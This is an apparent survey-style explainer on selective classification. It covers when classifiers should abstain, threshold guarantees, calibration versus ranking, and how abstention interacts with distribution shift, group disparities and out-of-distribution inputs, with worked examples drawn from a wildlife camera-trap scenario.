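A model's accuracy on familiar data may not predict its accuracy in a new setting, where there are often no labels to measure it with. Letting the model decline to answer can limit the harm from its errors. If the reserve's software passes low-confidence photographs to a ranger, it can lose accuracy in a new setting without filling the records with wrong labels. This only works if the software has low confidence on the photographs it is likely to mislabel.

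### Coverage and selective risk

A selective predictor consists of a predictor h and a selection function g. The function g is 1 for inputs that h answers and 0 for inputs that go to someone else. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those:

coverage = E[g(x)]
selective risk = E[ℓ(h(x), y) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

If the software answers 800 of 1,000 photographs and gets 40 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%.

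In most systems, g compares a confidence score with a threshold. The usual score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The softmax function turns a network's raw class scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the MSP is the largest of these. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 raises coverage from almost zero to 100%, and the risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as this happens. With a useful score, the curve starts low and rises, because most errors have low confidence and are accepted last.

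### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain in a 1957 paper on character recognition, which *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) describes as the first study in the field. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs c. Let p(x) be the probability of the most likely species given the photograph x. Answering with that species costs 1 − p(x) on average, and abstaining costs c. The decision on one photograph does not affect the cost of any other, so the total is lowest when each photograph gets the cheaper option:

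abstain if 1 − p(x) > c

If a ranger needs one minute to label a photograph and 20 minutes to find and correct a wrong label, c is 1/20. The software should then answer only when its probability of error is at most 5%.

In the otter and marten example, the background is right 95% of the time and the shape 92% of the time. The two cues agree in 87.8% of photographs, and when they agree, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. When they conflict, the better guess is wrong 38% of the time. Chow's rule with c at 0.05 therefore answers when the cues agree and abstains when they conflict. Its selective risk is 0.5%, compared with 5% if the model always answered.

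The same rule gives the best possible risk-coverage curve. Suppose a rule answers a photograph with a 10% probability of error and declines one with a 3% probability. Answering the second photograph instead of the first lowers the expected number of errors and leaves coverage unchanged. So at any coverage, the best rule answers the inputs with the lowest probability of error, which means applying a threshold to p(x).

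The cost c is often hard to state. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification*, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set explicit costs aside for this reason and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. A user can then fix the acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the 20th percentile of the confidence scores on held-out data.

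Chow's rule depends on the probability of error for a given photograph, not on how common such photographs are, so it would remain optimal under covariate shift if p(x) were known. In practice, the rule uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in place of p(x), and the network learned the MSP from the training distribution. If P(y|x) changes, the learned probabilities no longer match it. No training example constrained the probabilities for inputs outside the training distribution's support, and networks are often confident on those inputs anyway. For such inputs, a rule that uses these probabilities needs a second term that measures how unfamiliar the input is.

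### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with high probability. The method takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a target error rate, a permitted failure probability δ, and m labelled examples not used in training.

It sorts the examples by confidence and runs a binary search over possible thresholds, which takes about log₂ m steps. At each step, it counts the n examples above the threshold and the e errors among them. It then finds the error rate b at which so few errors would be very unlikely, by solving

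P(at most e errors in n independent trials, each with error probability b) = δ / (number of steps)

If b is below the target, the search lowers the threshold to gain coverage; otherwise it raises the threshold. Any of the tested thresholds might look good by luck, so the search uses the union bound again and divides δ by the number of steps.

With 10,000 held-out photographs, the search has 14 steps, so if δ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0036. Suppose that 500 photographs lie above some threshold and the software labels all of them correctly. The equation becomes (1 − b)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0036, so b is 1.1%. The reserve can then be confident that the true error rate above this threshold is at most 1.1%.

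Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network whose error without abstention was about 6.5%. They chose thresholds on half of the 10,000 validation images and checked them on the other half, with δ set to 0.001.

| Target error | Error on the other half | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The method guaranteed an error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage on ImageNet, where a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

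The guarantee's assumptions all concern the data, so it would hold even for a badly trained classifier or a meaningless confidence score, although the achievable error rate might then be far above the target. The binomial formula treats each held-out example above the threshold as an independent trial with the same probability of error, and the guarantee carries over to a new input only if that input comes from the same distribution. Under a shift, both the share of inputs above the threshold and the error rate among them can change. The reserve could detect a change in the share by counting how many photographs the software answers, but it would need new labels to detect a change in the error rate.

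### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if answers with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time, answers with confidence 0.6 are right 60% of the time, and so on. Chow's rule with a known cost requires a calibrated score, because it compares a probability with that cost. A threshold chosen on held-out data needs only a good ranking, with correct answers above incorrect ones. Squaring every score would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking and the risk-coverage curve unchanged. Conversely, a model that is right 95% of the time and reports 0.95 for every photograph is calibrated, but its score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

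Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real scores fall short of a perfect ranking. Let a be the model's accuracy without abstention. A perfect ranking places all correct answers first, so at coverage q the accuracy on answered inputs is 1 if q is at most a, and a/q if q is larger. The selective-classification gap is the shortfall from this accuracy. They bound the gap by a sum of terms for ambiguous labels, the limits of the model, ranking errors and sampling noise, plus a remainder that covers imperfect optimisation and distribution shift.

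Averaging the gap over all coverages summarises the curve in one number, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and −a ln a for a random one, where a is the model's accuracy. A random ranking has an average gap of 0.05 when accuracy is 95%, but 0.35 when accuracy is 50%. In the experiments on shifted data, the gap can therefore grow simply because the model makes more mistakes, even if its ranking is no worse.

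Many calibration methods apply one increasing function to all confidence scores, so they cannot change the ranking of inputs. Temperature scaling, the most popular method, divides the raw class scores by a constant T before the softmax. With three or more classes, this can reorder two inputs, though it rarely does. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw scores of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.58 and 0.51, and at T = 3 they are 0.41 and 0.43. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap nearly unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changes the ranking.

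Other methods build abstention into training, for example by adding an "abstain" class. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found that none was best overall. Most did not differ significantly, so the simple MSP threshold fairly represents the approach.

### What unfamiliar inputs do to the error rate

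Suppose the reserve has chosen a threshold with 5% error at 80% coverage on ID photographs. Later, a fifth of the photographs are OOD. The software answers half of these, and half of those answers are wrong. Out of 1,000 photographs:

| | Photographs | Answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 800 | 640 | 32 |
| OOD | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 82 |

The error rate among answers is 82/740, or 11%, more than twice what the reserve expected. The OOD photographs account for 14% of the answers but 61% of the errors. On ID photographs, the threshold still works as expected. Coverage has dropped from 80% to 74%, which might alert the staff, but a foggy month could cause the same drop. If only 1% of the photographs were OOD, the error rate would be 5.3%, close enough to the expected rate for most purposes.

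A threshold can also fail when every input looks familiar. The otter and marten model answers only when background and shape agree, and has an error of 0.5% at 88% coverage. At a new site, the background matches the species only half the time. The cues then agree on the right species in 46% of photographs and on the wrong one in 4%, so the model answers for 50% of photographs and 8% of its answers are wrong. The shift changed P(y|x), but each of these photographs could have appeared in the training data, so a test for unfamiliar individual inputs would not detect the shift.

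### Question answering across domains

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) were the first to study this problem in language processing, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, a pre-trained language network, on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are phrases in a given Wikipedia passage. They tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from another dataset, such as one based on news articles or trivia. The network's accuracy was 81% on SQuAD and between 18% and 48% on the five other datasets.

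The network was less confident on average on the unfamiliar questions, but its confidence did not fall enough to match its lower accuracy. At an MSP of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on the others. If abstaining carries a loss of 0.3, then under Chow's rule the network should answer these SQuAD questions, which have a 20% probability of error, and abstain on the others, which have a 55% probability. A threshold on the MSP cannot do this, because both groups have the same MSP.

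Poor calibration can harm a ranking when scores are wrong in different ways for different kinds of question. Here they were too low for familiar SQuAD questions and too high for unfamiliar ones, so wrong answers to unfamiliar questions ranked alongside right answers to familiar ones. If scores had been too high by the same amount everywhere, a different threshold would have fixed the problem. Scores on SQuAD were too low because the test accepted several answers to a question, while training had supplied only one. Removing the extra answers fixed this, but scores on unfamiliar questions were still too high.

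To improve the ranking, Kamath and colleagues trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was correct. It was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with only seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from an OOD dataset other than the one used in the test. They averaged the results over all 20 ordered pairs of OOD datasets.

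| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MSP, with BERT also trained on the other OOD data | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and other OOD data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 48% to 56%. More than two-thirds of this gain came without any OOD data, so most of it came from making better use of the network's own probabilities and the passage length. Exposure to other OOD data added 2.4 points. This exposure helped more when that data resembled the OOD test data, as when both used snippets of web pages. No other dataset helped much on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

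Without passage length, the calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy dropped from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible answers, but length also differs greatly between datasets, so it probably gave the calibrator a crude measure of which dataset a question came from.

When the test questions all came from SQuAD, or all came from another dataset, the calibrator had almost no advantage over the MSP. The MSP ranked answers well within each kind of question, but less well when the two kinds were mixed, as they usually are for a system that occasionally receives unfamiliar inputs.

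Kamath and colleagues also considered abstaining on all unfamiliar questions. This would discard many right answers, because BERT answered 40% to 48% of questions correctly in four of the five out-of-distribution datasets. An outlier detector also did poorly as a selection rule in their tests. Some of the measured errors were not real errors, since in a sample of 100 confident trivia answers marked wrong, 62% were valid alternatives or differed slightly from the expected phrase.

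Their remedy is for shifts that nobody can sample in advance. When they allowed themselves 2,000 questions from the actual test dataset, training BERT on them and using the MSP worked better than training a calibrator.

### Images from a shifted distribution

Experiments on images have mostly shifted every test input at once, which tests whether confidence still ranks answers well within the shifted data. Rabanser and Papernot sheared, rotated and translated an artificial two-class dataset, applied 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, and used Camelyon17, the tumour images from five hospitals. The selective-classification gap widened in all three settings, and more so as the corruptions became more severe. Part of this widening would happen even if confidence ranked answers as well as before, because the gap can be larger when a model is less accurate.

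Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took 16 pre-trained image networks and trained a linear classifier on top of each for four datasets of satellite and aerial images. They then tested the models on images with artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity, and measured how much accuracy rose when each model abstained on the 10% of images it was least confident about. This gain shrank to around zero as the corruption grew, and it became slightly negative for a few networks.

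The figures for cloud, averaged over networks and datasets, show how much of this is due to confidence. The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the mean accuracy alone.

| | No cloud | Cloud, level 3 | Cloud, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Average gap to a perfect ranking | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Average gap for a random ranking | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
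| Largest possible gain from declining 10% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |

The ranking clearly got worse, with its gap rising from about a quarter of a random ranking's on clean images to half at level 3 and 70% at level 5. But it was still better than random, and even with a perfect score, declining a tenth of the images at level 5 would have added only 1.7 points of accuracy. The model was wrong on 85% of the images at that level, so it needed to decline most of them to be reliable on the rest.

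A confidence threshold fixed on clean images would still work on corrupted ones if confidence fell along with accuracy, but it did not fall nearly enough. Lehmann and colleagues found that almost every network became more overconfident as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not correct this. For the networks pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, the average difference between confidence and accuracy at cloud level 3 was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

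The corruptions were synthetic, and the thickest clouds may have hidden whatever would identify the scene, in which case no classifier could have done well on those images. The classifier should abstain on such images, so its overconfidence is a bigger problem than its lost accuracy.

### Language models

A language model can give at least two confidence scores: the probability it assigns to its answer, and the number it writes when asked how confident it is. Rabanser and Papernot tested the first on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, using two sizes of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3. The larger model was more accurate (74.5% vs. 59.6%) and had a smaller average gap to a perfect ranking (0.082 vs. 0.107).

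Tripling the number of parameters produced more right answers and a smaller gap, but relative to chance, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. A random ranking would have an average gap of 0.31 at the smaller model's accuracy and 0.22 at the larger one's. The measured gaps are 35% and 37% of these values. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the figure is 35% for both models. These tests did not involve a distribution shift.

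In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested both scores under a change in the input. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and reported its confidence in each answer. It received each video as 15 to 18 still frames. Without a threshold, it answered nearly every question and was wrong on 23.6%. Requiring a reported confidence of at least 0.71 lowered the error to 9.4% and the coverage to 63.7%.

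Ortiz then gave the model only six frames per video. The median reported confidence stayed at 0.9, which Ortiz takes as evidence that the model's confidence does not reflect how much information it has. But the error rate at the 0.71 threshold held at 9.3%, though coverage fell to 53.7%. Without a threshold, the error rate rose only to 27.4%, so most of the missing frames were not needed to answer the questions, and a large drop in confidence would have been unwarranted.

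The probabilities of the answer options give somewhat better evidence of overconfidence. With all frames, the model's top option had an average probability of 87% and was right 82% of the time. With frames from only the first half of the video, those figures were 86% and 77%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from about 5 points to 9, although 300 questions is a small sample for measuring a difference of this size.

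This is a mild shift, since the questions and videos stayed the same. Ortiz also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which models that process both images and text tended to answer when they should have admitted uncertainty. Changing the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it. For language models, there is good evidence that thresholds work on familiar questions and some evidence that the models are overconfident on others. The video experiment, however, is not an example of a threshold failing.

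### When abstention widens the difference between groups

A confidence threshold can raise average accuracy and still fail for part of the data. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary ERM models on five datasets with spurious features, including Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They raised the threshold step by step and recorded each group's accuracy. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets.

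On CelebA, the blond-hair dataset, worst-group accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, every group's accuracy rose, but unequally. Reducing overall coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On the remaining three datasets, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

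One of these three datasets consists of chest X-rays, and the task is to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube rather than the fluid. The model does worst on patients who have fluid but no tube or other device, and this group includes patients who have not yet been diagnosed or treated.

The explanation lies in how confident the errors are. Jones and colleagues define the margin of an answer as its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong, on a scale where 0 means a coin toss between two classes. With a threshold τ, the model abstains when the margin lies between −τ and τ. The accuracy among answers is therefore

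P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

Suppose the margins in a large group follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Accuracy is 84% without abstention and 96% with a threshold of 1, because the threshold removes most of the errors but only some of the correct answers. In a small group with mean −0.25 and the same standard deviation, accuracy is 40% without abstention and 32% with the threshold. The threshold lowers accuracy here because the group's confident answers are wrong more often than its unconfident ones.

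Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions including the normal, raising the threshold always increases a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50%, and always decreases it if it starts below. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%. The worst groups in Waterbirds and the X-rays started above 50%, but their margins were skewed towards confident errors, so the theorem does not cover their mixed results.

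A spurious feature tends to produce such errors. The optimal predictor for otters and martens has a confidence of only 62% when the two cues conflict, so a threshold would reject most photographs with a misleading background. But a network that relies too heavily on the background may also be confident in its predictions for those photographs, and the threshold then accepts its mistakes.

Jones and colleagues tested whether the groups' different starting accuracies could account for the widening. They compared the models with a baseline that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but abstains without regard to group. The models did substantially worse than this baseline on the worst group. Jones and colleagues also proved that a model can match the baseline only under conditions that become harder to meet as the initial difference in accuracy grows.

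This suggested reducing the difference between the groups before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained by group DRO, which minimises the risk of the worst group. The groups then had similar accuracies without abstention. Their margins also had similar distributions, although the training objective does not require this. Worst-group accuracy now rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. It rose about as fast as in the group-blind comparison, but fell slightly short on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Because this remedy uses group DRO, it needs group labels for the training data.

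## The optimal rule for abstaining when some inputs are out-of-distribution

Kamath and colleagues found that a model can be equally confident about familiar and unfamiliar inputs while making far more errors on the unfamiliar ones. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) cannot separate the two, so a better rule needs information besides confidence. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) derives the optimal rule for a stream that mixes ID and OOD inputs. The rule uses both confidence and the density ratio, which is how much more probable an input is under the OOD distribution than under the training distribution.

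### Deriving the rule

Suppose some of the reserve's photographs come from the training distribution P and the rest from another distribution, P_out. The software can give a wrong answer to an ID photograph, abstain on an ID photograph, or answer an OOD photograph. Narasimhan and colleagues give these three outcomes the weights 1 − c_in − c_out, c_in and c_out, and minimise

(1 − c_in − c_out) × P(answered and wrong) + c_in × P(not answered) + c_out × P_out(answered)

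As with Chow's rule, we can compare the options for each photograph x separately. Abstaining adds c_in × P(x) to the total. Answering with species y adds

(1 − c_in − c_out) × P(x) × (1 − P(y|x)) + c_out × P_out(x)

The most probable species makes this sum smallest. Let p(x) be the probability of that species, and let d(x) = P_out(x)/P(x) be the density ratio. Dividing both options by P(x) gives the rule:

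abstain if (1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p(x)) + c_out × d(x) > c_in

If x can occur only under P_out, abstaining costs nothing and answering costs something, so the best choice is always to abstain.

When c_out is zero, the density ratio drops out and the rule reduces to Chow's rule, which abstains when the probability of error exceeds c_in/(1 − c_in). When c_in and c_out add up to 1, errors on ID photographs carry no weight, so the rule becomes pure OOD detection and abstains whenever d(x) exceeds c_in/c_out.

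Between these extremes both terms matter. The table shows four photographs, with c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.2.

| Confidence p(x) | Density ratio d(x) | 0.7 × (1 − p(x)) | 0.2 × d(x) | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.009 | Answer |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.400 | 0.407 | Abstain |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.140 | 0.002 | 0.142 | Abstain |
| 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.130 | Abstain |

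No confidence threshold can give the right decision for both photographs with a confidence of 0.99, because they need different decisions. An OOD detector alone would also fail, because the two photographs with a density ratio of 0.01 need different decisions too. For the photograph with a confidence of 0.90, neither term reaches 0.1 by itself, but their sum does.

The rule amounts to a confidence threshold that rises as inputs become less familiar. At these costs, the software predicts only if its confidence is at least 85.7% when the density ratio is zero, and at least 94.3% when the ratio is 0.3. Above a ratio of 0.5, it always abstains.

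### How the share of OOD inputs enters

The weights c_in and c_out conceal how common OOD photographs are, because each probability in the objective refers to only one of the two distributions. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive a version that shows the share explicitly. Let π be the share of OOD photographs in the stream. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, abstaining costs c on any photograph, and every answer to an OOD photograph is wrong because it shows an unknown species. Their rule then becomes

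abstain if (1 − p(x)) + (1 − c) × π/(1 − π) × d(x) > c

For the reserve, c was 1/20. If 1% of photographs are OOD, the software should reject a fully confident answer only when the density ratio exceeds 5.2. If 20% are OOD, the threshold falls to 0.21.

This is Chow's rule again, applied to the whole stream. In the mixed stream, the probability that an answer to photograph x is wrong is

[(1 − π)(1 − p(x)) + π d(x)] / [(1 − π) + π d(x)]

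Requiring this to exceed c and rearranging gives the same inequality. The confidence threshold fails on unknown species because p(x) does not include them, so the rule needs the density ratio to account for them.

A user who cannot state costs can set limits instead. Narasimhan and colleagues let the user limit the share of inputs rejected and choose a weight c_fn for answering an OOD input, with weight 1 − c_fn for answering an ID input wrongly. Franc and colleagues consider limits on the shares of ID and OOD inputs accepted, and on the proportion of accepted inputs that are ID. In each version, the optimal rule uses a weighted sum of the same two quantities, but the weights differ. On a synthetic problem, Franc and colleagues required a selector to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. A threshold on the density ratio left an error rate of 15.7% among the accepted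 ID inputs, and the best weighted sum left 13.3%. A threshold on the probability of error could not meet both limits.

### An unseen class can raise confidence

Suppose that raccoon dogs have reached the reserve, and that a blurred photograph shows a raccoon dog with probability 90%, a badger with probability 9% and a fox with probability 1%. A model trained before they arrived has to divide all the probability among the species in its training data. Even if it has learned the training distribution perfectly, it gives this photograph a 90% probability of being a badger. A second photograph shows a badger with probability 60% and a fox with probability 40%. A confidence threshold would reject the second photograph before the first, although the first probably shows the new species.

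In general, let u(x) be the probability that x belongs to the unseen class. The model's probability for a known class is that class's true probability in the new stream divided by 1 − u(x). Under pure OOD detection, the best rule rejects x when u(x) exceeds some limit t. Narasimhan and colleagues show that this is the same as rejecting x when its confidence is at least

(highest true probability of any known class) / (1 − t)

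With t at 0.5, this threshold is 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 for the probable raccoon dog, whose confidence of 0.90 is far above it. For the ambiguous photograph, the threshold is 0.60/0.5 = 1.2, which is higher than any possible confidence. Narasimhan and colleagues call this rule the opposite of the usual one, since it rejects inputs whose confidence is above the threshold. But the threshold varies between inputs, so high confidence does not generally indicate an unseen class.

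Confidence may also contain no information about the unseen class. If nine known classes are always equally probable, the MSP is 1/9 whether u(x) is 1% or 99%. Narasimhan and colleagues also simulated four classes as round clouds of points and treated one class as unseen. The highest probability among the three known classes was considerably higher for points from the unseen class than for points from the known classes. This can happen because confidence rises with distance from the boundaries between known classes, and a new class may lie far from all those boundaries.

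### Estimating the density ratio

To apply the rule, the reserve needs estimates of p(x) and d(x). The classifier supplies the first, but the training data contain no examples from P_out for estimating the second. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that no learning algorithm trained only on ID data can guarantee a result close to the best rule for every possible OOD distribution, however many examples it is trained on. The only exception is when all the algorithm's candidate rules abstain on the same inputs. This is because the same training sample is compatible with every P_out, and different choices of P_out require rejecting different inputs.

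One option is to assume something about OOD inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues use the score of an existing OOD detector in place of the density ratio in the optimal rule. They call such methods plug-in estimators because the methods substitute estimates into the rule's formula. The resulting loss is close to that of the optimal rule if the estimates of both p(x) and d(x) are accurate on average, but a detector's score need not approximate a density ratio.

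An earlier method, SIRC, also combines confidence with a detector's score. Guoxuan Xia and Christos-Savvas Bouganis proposed it in 2022. If s(x) is a score that is higher for familiar inputs, SIRC abstains when the following product is large:

(1 − p(x)) × (1 + exp(−b × (s(x) − a)))

The constants a and b come from the scores of ID data. SIRC multiplies the probability of error by a larger number when the input is unfamiliar. But if p(x) is 1, the product is zero however unfamiliar the input is, whereas the two-term rule can still reject it. SIRC therefore cannot match the best rule in general, as Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. both point out.

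The alternative is to collect unlabelled inputs while the system is in use. Most of them may be ID, but the density ratio can still be recovered. Suppose a share m of the collected photographs is ID. A classifier that learns to tell them from the training photographs gives an estimate of P_mix(x)/P(x), where P_mix is the distribution of the collected photographs. The density ratio is then

d(x) = (P_mix(x)/P(x) − m) / (1 − m)

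If m is 90% and P_mix(x)/P(x) is 1.1 for a photograph, d(x) is (1.1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 2. If P_mix(x)/P(x) were instead estimated as 1.0, d(x) would be 1, so errors in the ratio grow tenfold when only a tenth of the collected photographs are OOD. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate m from photographs that are certain to be ID, because d(x) is zero for these and P_mix(x)/P(x) therefore equals m.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

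Narasimhan and colleagues tested all these rules on streams in which half of the inputs were OOD. They set c_fn to 0.75, so an answer to an OOD input counted three times as much as a wrong answer to an ID input. They divided the total penalty by the number of answers and averaged the result over different rates of abstention. This average is the area under a risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. Abstaining at random would give at least 0.375, because half of the answers would go to OOD inputs, with a penalty of 0.75 each.

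The first experiments used a CIFAR-100 classifier. For the detector score, the plug-in rules used either the L1 score, which measures the size of the network's internal features, or the residual score, which measures how far those features lie from the directions common in training.

| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | Scenes (Places365) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.350 |
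| SIRC, residual score | 0.270 | 0.333 | 0.355 |
| Two-term rule, L1 score | 0.223 | 0.286 | 0.241 |
| Two-term rule, residual score | 0.204 | 0.308 | 0.461 |
| Two-term rule, ratio learned from unlabelled data | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.249 |

With house numbers as the OOD data, the two-term rule lowered the area from 0.318 to 0.204. With textures, the same version of the rule did much worse than confidence alone because the residual score was misleading. In a related test, that score ranked a random texture as more unfamiliar than a random ID image only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

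The learned ratio did worse than the L1 score on all three of these OOD sets, probably because the unlabelled data contained a different kind of OOD image. When the unlabelled data contained the same kind as the test data, the learned ratio was best on five of seven OOD sets, although only 10% of those unlabelled images were OOD.

The second term helped more when the penalty for answering OOD inputs, c_fn, was higher. On the house numbers, the best two-term rule lowered the area from 0.261 to 0.228 when c_fn was 0.5, and from 0.350 to 0.185 when it was 0.9.

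On ImageNet, with no OOD data for training, the outcome depended almost entirely on which detector score the rule used. With the L1 score, the rule did worse than plain confidence on all eight OOD sets. On photographs of faces, its area was 0.337, compared with 0.241 for confidence. With the residual score, the area for faces fell to 0.145, and the rule gave the best result on five of the eight sets but did worse than confidence on the other three.

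SIRC with the residual score did better than the two-term rule on those three sets. Narasimhan and colleagues report that SIRC often does better when density-ratio estimates are poor. This is probably because the two-term rule adds its terms, so a bad detector score can completely outweigh confidence. SIRC multiplies them, which prevents this when confidence is close to 1.

Better OOD detection did not always produce better selective prediction. On scenes, a method trained with extra OOD images had a slightly higher detection AUROC than the two-term rule with the L1 score (0.725 compared with 0.718). But its area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.305, compared with 0.286 for the two-term rule, which also accounts for errors on ID images.

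### What a good estimate of the ratio adds

Franc and colleagues tested how well the two-term rule works with a better density ratio. They used an ImageNet classifier and learned the ratio from unlabelled data. Half of this data was OOD and came from the same dataset as the OOD test images. Their measure gives equal weight to the error rate on accepted ID inputs and the share of OOD inputs accepted, and is averaged over the share of ID inputs accepted. The table shows this measure in per cent for three OOD datasets. The first, SSB-hard, contains categories similar to ImageNet's.

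| Method | SSB-hard | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 17.47 | 9.35 | 12.15 |
| Learned density ratio alone | 14.25 | 12.70 | 13.19 |
| SIRC with the learned ratio | 14.27 | 8.02 | 10.50 |
| Two-term rule with the learned ratio | 6.37 | 4.16 | 4.38 |

Neither quantity did well alone, but their weighted sum cut the measure by more than half. On SSB-hard, the best combination of confidence with an existing detector score used SIRC and reached only 16.99. So the formula brought little benefit without a good estimate of the density ratio.

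The difference between adding and multiplying may also be smaller than it appears in the table. When Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from known OOD examples and tuned each formula on the test data, SIRC scored 6.59 on SSB-hard and the two-term rule scored 5.88. SIRC did slightly better on another dataset. Much of SIRC's disadvantage therefore comes from the usual way of setting its constants. In practice nobody can tune a rule on the test data, so the two-term rule still has an advantage because its weights follow from the costs.

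The experiment also relies on future OOD inputs resembling those already collected. A reserve that has recorded a season of night photographs could use them to estimate the ratio for next season's night photographs, but not for photographs of a species that has yet to arrive.

### Counting right answers to OOD inputs

The objective of Narasimhan and colleagues penalises every answer to an OOD input by c_out, even a correct one. This makes sense for unknown species, where any answer is wrong, but less sense for a deer photographed by an unfamiliar camera. The network Kamath and colleagues tested also answered many unfamiliar questions correctly, and this objective would count those answers as errors.

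Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, therefore count only wrong answers, whatever the source of the input, and argue that even a perfect OOD detector is inadequate by this measure. Suppose the software has an error rate of 5% on 800 familiar photographs and 50% on 200 photographs from new cameras. A perfect OOD detector would reject all 200 photographs from new cameras, discarding 100 right answers, and keep the 40 errors on familiar photographs. A perfect error detector would keep all 860 right answers and no wrong ones.

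Liang and colleagues compared scores that need no retraining. Their own score is the margin, the difference between the network's two highest raw class scores. They also tested the MSP and several OOD detectors, including the energy score, which combines all the raw class scores, and a score based on distance to the nearest training examples. The table gives the error rate among answered inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage.

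| Score | ImageNet with unseen classes added | Camera traps, familiar and new sites | Product reviews, familiar and new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 12.6% | 10.1% | 14.0% |
| Margin | 11.7% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 10.8% | 10.7% | 20.1% |
| Energy | 18.1% | 34.4% | 14.4% |

On camera traps and reviews, where every input belonged to a known class, no OOD detector beat the MSP, and some did far worse. When a quarter of the images showed unseen classes, the distance score had the best average and the margin did nearly as well. When the model answered no more than the top-ranked 10% of images, its average error was 13.1% with the MSP and 1.0% with the margin. Some failures of a confidence threshold therefore come from the choice of confidence score, and a better score from the same network can reduce them without a separate OOD detector.

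### Likelihood ratios for right and wrong answers

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best selector for this cost from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier's answer is right and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the probability density of the inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w(x) that of the inputs it gets wrong. Among all selectors that reject the same share of right answers, the one that accepts the fewest wrong answers puts a threshold on

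p_c(x) / p_w(x)

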